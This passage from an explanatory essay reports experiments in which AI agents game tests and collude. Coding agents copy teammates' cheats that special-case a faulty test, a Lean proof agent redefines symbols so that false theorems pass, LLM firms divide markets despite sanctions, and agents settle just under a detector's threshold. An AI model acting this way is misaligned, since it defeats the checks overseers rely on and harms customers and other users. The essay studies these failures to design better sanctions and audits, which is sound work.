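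The threat of sanctions alone did not stop most firms from coordinating. The controller applied at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, with the first coming around the fifth round on average. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. Only nine runs could be cases of pure deterrence. In the other 81, the system mostly corrected firms after they had begun to divide the market, although fear of another fine may have helped to deter them later. The paper does not report how often the detector raised a false alarm, so some sanctions may have fallen on firms that were competing.

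### What else could explain the result

The detector and the collusion rating both rely on market concentration and specialisation. The notices also advise firms to "diversify across commodities", and a firm that does so improves its rating whether or not its customers benefit.

The rating can be badly wrong about harm to customers. In the original experiment, the price of a product in dollars was 100 minus half the number of units that the two firms made. Suppose firm 1 can make A for $40 and B for $50, and firm 2 the reverse. The formula then gives these results:

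| What each firm makes | Price of each product | Profit per firm | Collusion rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: about 47 of its cheaper product and 27 of the other | $63.33 | $1,444 | None |
| Complete division: 60 of its cheaper product only | $70.00 | $1,800 | Severe |
| Lopsided output: 80 of its cheaper product and 5 of the other | $57.50 | $1,438 | Severe |
| Shared restraint: 30 of each | $70.00 | $1,500 | None |

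Firms in the original experiment often settled close to the lopsided output. The collusion rating for that output is severe, although customers pay less than under competition. If both firms hold back and make 30 of each product, customers pay as much as in a completely divided market, but the rating shows no collusion. The detector might flag the firms' unusually similar quantities, but the rating used to judge the experiment would not reflect that similarity.

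Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report profits rather than prices. Total profit was 16% lower with sanctions than with no rules, partly because of the fines. The experiment supports the claim that sanctions made firms less likely to divide the market, but it doesn't establish that customers paid less.

The sanctioned firms also received much more information than firms under the written prohibition. Their notices changed every round and included details such as "1 clean round (1 more needed for relief)". Firms under the prohibition saw the same text each time and got no feedback on their behaviour. Feedback and advice might have produced some or all of the improvement without any fines.

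The researchers gave the sanctions another advantage by tuning them in the same market. They tried several versions of the system, chose one that reduced severe collusion, and adjusted its settings one by one to see which mattered. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs, which guards against picking a version that was merely lucky. But they describe no similar search for the best wording of the prohibition, and a system tuned in one market may do worse in another.

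For a better comparison, researchers could give every firm the same feedback and advice but fine only some of them. They would put equal effort into developing the prohibition and the sanctions, then test the final versions in a new market, perhaps with three firms or with firms that set prices. If customers paid no more when firms received notices without fines, the shop could replace its fines with a weekly email to sellers.

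The difference between 44.4% and 5.6% is still large and appears in every pairing, which is good evidence that the whole package of notices, advice and fines reduced market division more than one fixed prohibition did. All three models were small, fast ones from 2025, so newer models might respond differently to either approach.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The firms in the market experiment could see each other's quantities but not each other's reasoning. Agents that work as a team often share much more, and Vaid's 2026 study tested what happens when one of them cheats.

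The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions banned tricks such as writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

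Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents worked in teams, the system labelled each submission in a shared record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. Nearly all the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated too.

Correcting the label afterwards reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating teammate "was penalized". Cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so almost all of them were labeled "rejected" in the record. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat.

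Even in the audit, the agents learned only that a teammate had suffered an unspecified penalty, whereas a firm in the market experiment could lose its entire profit. Vaid did not vary the size of the penalty or threaten the agents with a specific one, so the results provide little evidence about heavier sanctions.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label matters and why agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. The record also gives agents working code for a test that no honest program can pass, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

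A poorly designed check can cause cheating by itself. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although their record was empty. Without that statement, only 4 of 68 cheated. The statement was true, so the agents had correctly learned that the system rewarded something their instructions prohibited.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours with no labels. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

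Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends hidden tests before acceptance and a way for honest agents to get an acceptance reversed. Shared habits also seemed to last within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

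In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in mathematics where an agent found a cheat itself. The agents were writing computer-checked proofs in Lean, and one discovered that it could change what the symbols in a theorem meant, so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

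To avoid spreading such methods, the shop could tell sellers' agents that a competitor has paid a fine but give the evidence only to auditors and the seller involved. Vaid leaves to later research whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from spreading.

The results also count against relying on penalties alone. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) argues that rules for AI must rest exclusively on a formal "or else", because nobody can assume that agents have absorbed human values. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, with no threat of a penalty. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this behaviour may depend on the model and the setting. A deployer can't safely assume that a model will behave well,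 but choosing one that rarely cheats would reduce the need for sanctions.

### Who may change the rules

In the market experiment, the researchers wrote the rules, set the fines and built the detector. The shop would probably do the same on its own website. It also earns commission from sellers, so it might be tempted to relax a rule for a large seller or raise the fines on a small one. Sellers need some protection against the shop changing the rules whenever it likes.

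Ghoroghi proposes two levels of rules. The people and companies involved can change ordinary rules fairly easily, while "entrenched" rules require a more demanding procedure. In the office example, the ordinary summer limit is 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise it to 27°C for a period in return for payment. The 28°C ceiling is entrenched, and changing it requires notice, the consent of every group involved and a human's sign-off. The software allows for a possible error of 1.2°C when it checks the ceiling, but not when it checks the ordinary limit, because those who agreed to that limit can settle the risk between themselves.

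Ghoroghi decides where a rule belongs by comparing two worst cases. One is the harm that the parties present could do to absent or future people if they could change the rule easily. The other is the harm from being stuck with a bad rule. If the first is worse, the rule should be entrenched. The shop could treat the exact size of a fine as an ordinary rule and adjust it with experience. A seller's right to appeal should be harder to remove, because the shop would be most tempted to remove it during a dispute.

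A governance system also needs rules about what counts as a valid rule change. King distinguishes the procedure for changing a rule from the limits that higher rules place on its content. If an employee doubles the fines without the required notice to sellers, the change is invalid and the old fines still apply. If the shop follows the procedure but adopts a rule that breaks data protection law, the change takes effect under the shop's procedure but violates a higher rule. Software can check for both problems if someone has written the procedures and limits formally.

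Someone also has to check whether the sanctions are working. Yan and colleagues describe a model of sanctioning in which one role is to watch whether agents behave better after a sanction, and another is to revise the rules based on the results. Separating these roles from the detector would make it harder for whoever built the detector to hide its mistakes.

In the market experiment, a fined firm could recover by changing what it produced, but it could not appeal on the grounds that the detector was wrong. This is a serious omission, because even competing firms specialise somewhat when one can make a product more cheaply. A real seller might stop stocking toasters because its supplier went bankrupt, and it should be able to present the supplier's letter as evidence.

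Ghoroghi would let agents appeal to an independent audit body in which people decide the case, using evidence that includes the system's record of past errors. Such appeals are harder when software blocks an action, because nobody can measure what would have happened. The auditors would have to rerun the refused plan on a more detailed model of the building, using the actual weather and occupancy. Rules that agents can break have an advantage here, because after a sanction the auditors can examine the action and its consequences. This is less help to people the action has already harmed, and Ghoroghi accepts that office workers need protection from dangerous heat in advance.

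Publishing the rules in full makes them fairer but also easier to exploit. If sellers know that the detector reacts when one of them has 65% of a market, their agents can settle at 64%. Ghoroghi suggests limiting how often an agent can test the boundary, penalising agents that keep ending up close to it, and publishing a method for setting the threshold rather than a fixed number. These measures would make the rules harder to exploit, but they would also make it harder for honest sellers to tell whether they were complying. The free warning in the governance graph helps because it gives a seller that accidentally crosses a hidden threshold a chance to change course before it loses money.

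Someone must also pay when the system makes a mistake. Ghoroghi's candidates include the building's owner, the company that maintains the checking software, the agents' suppliers, and a fund financed by a levy on every agent. The shop is the obvious choice to compensate wrongly fined sellers, since it wrote the rules, chose the detector and collected the fines.
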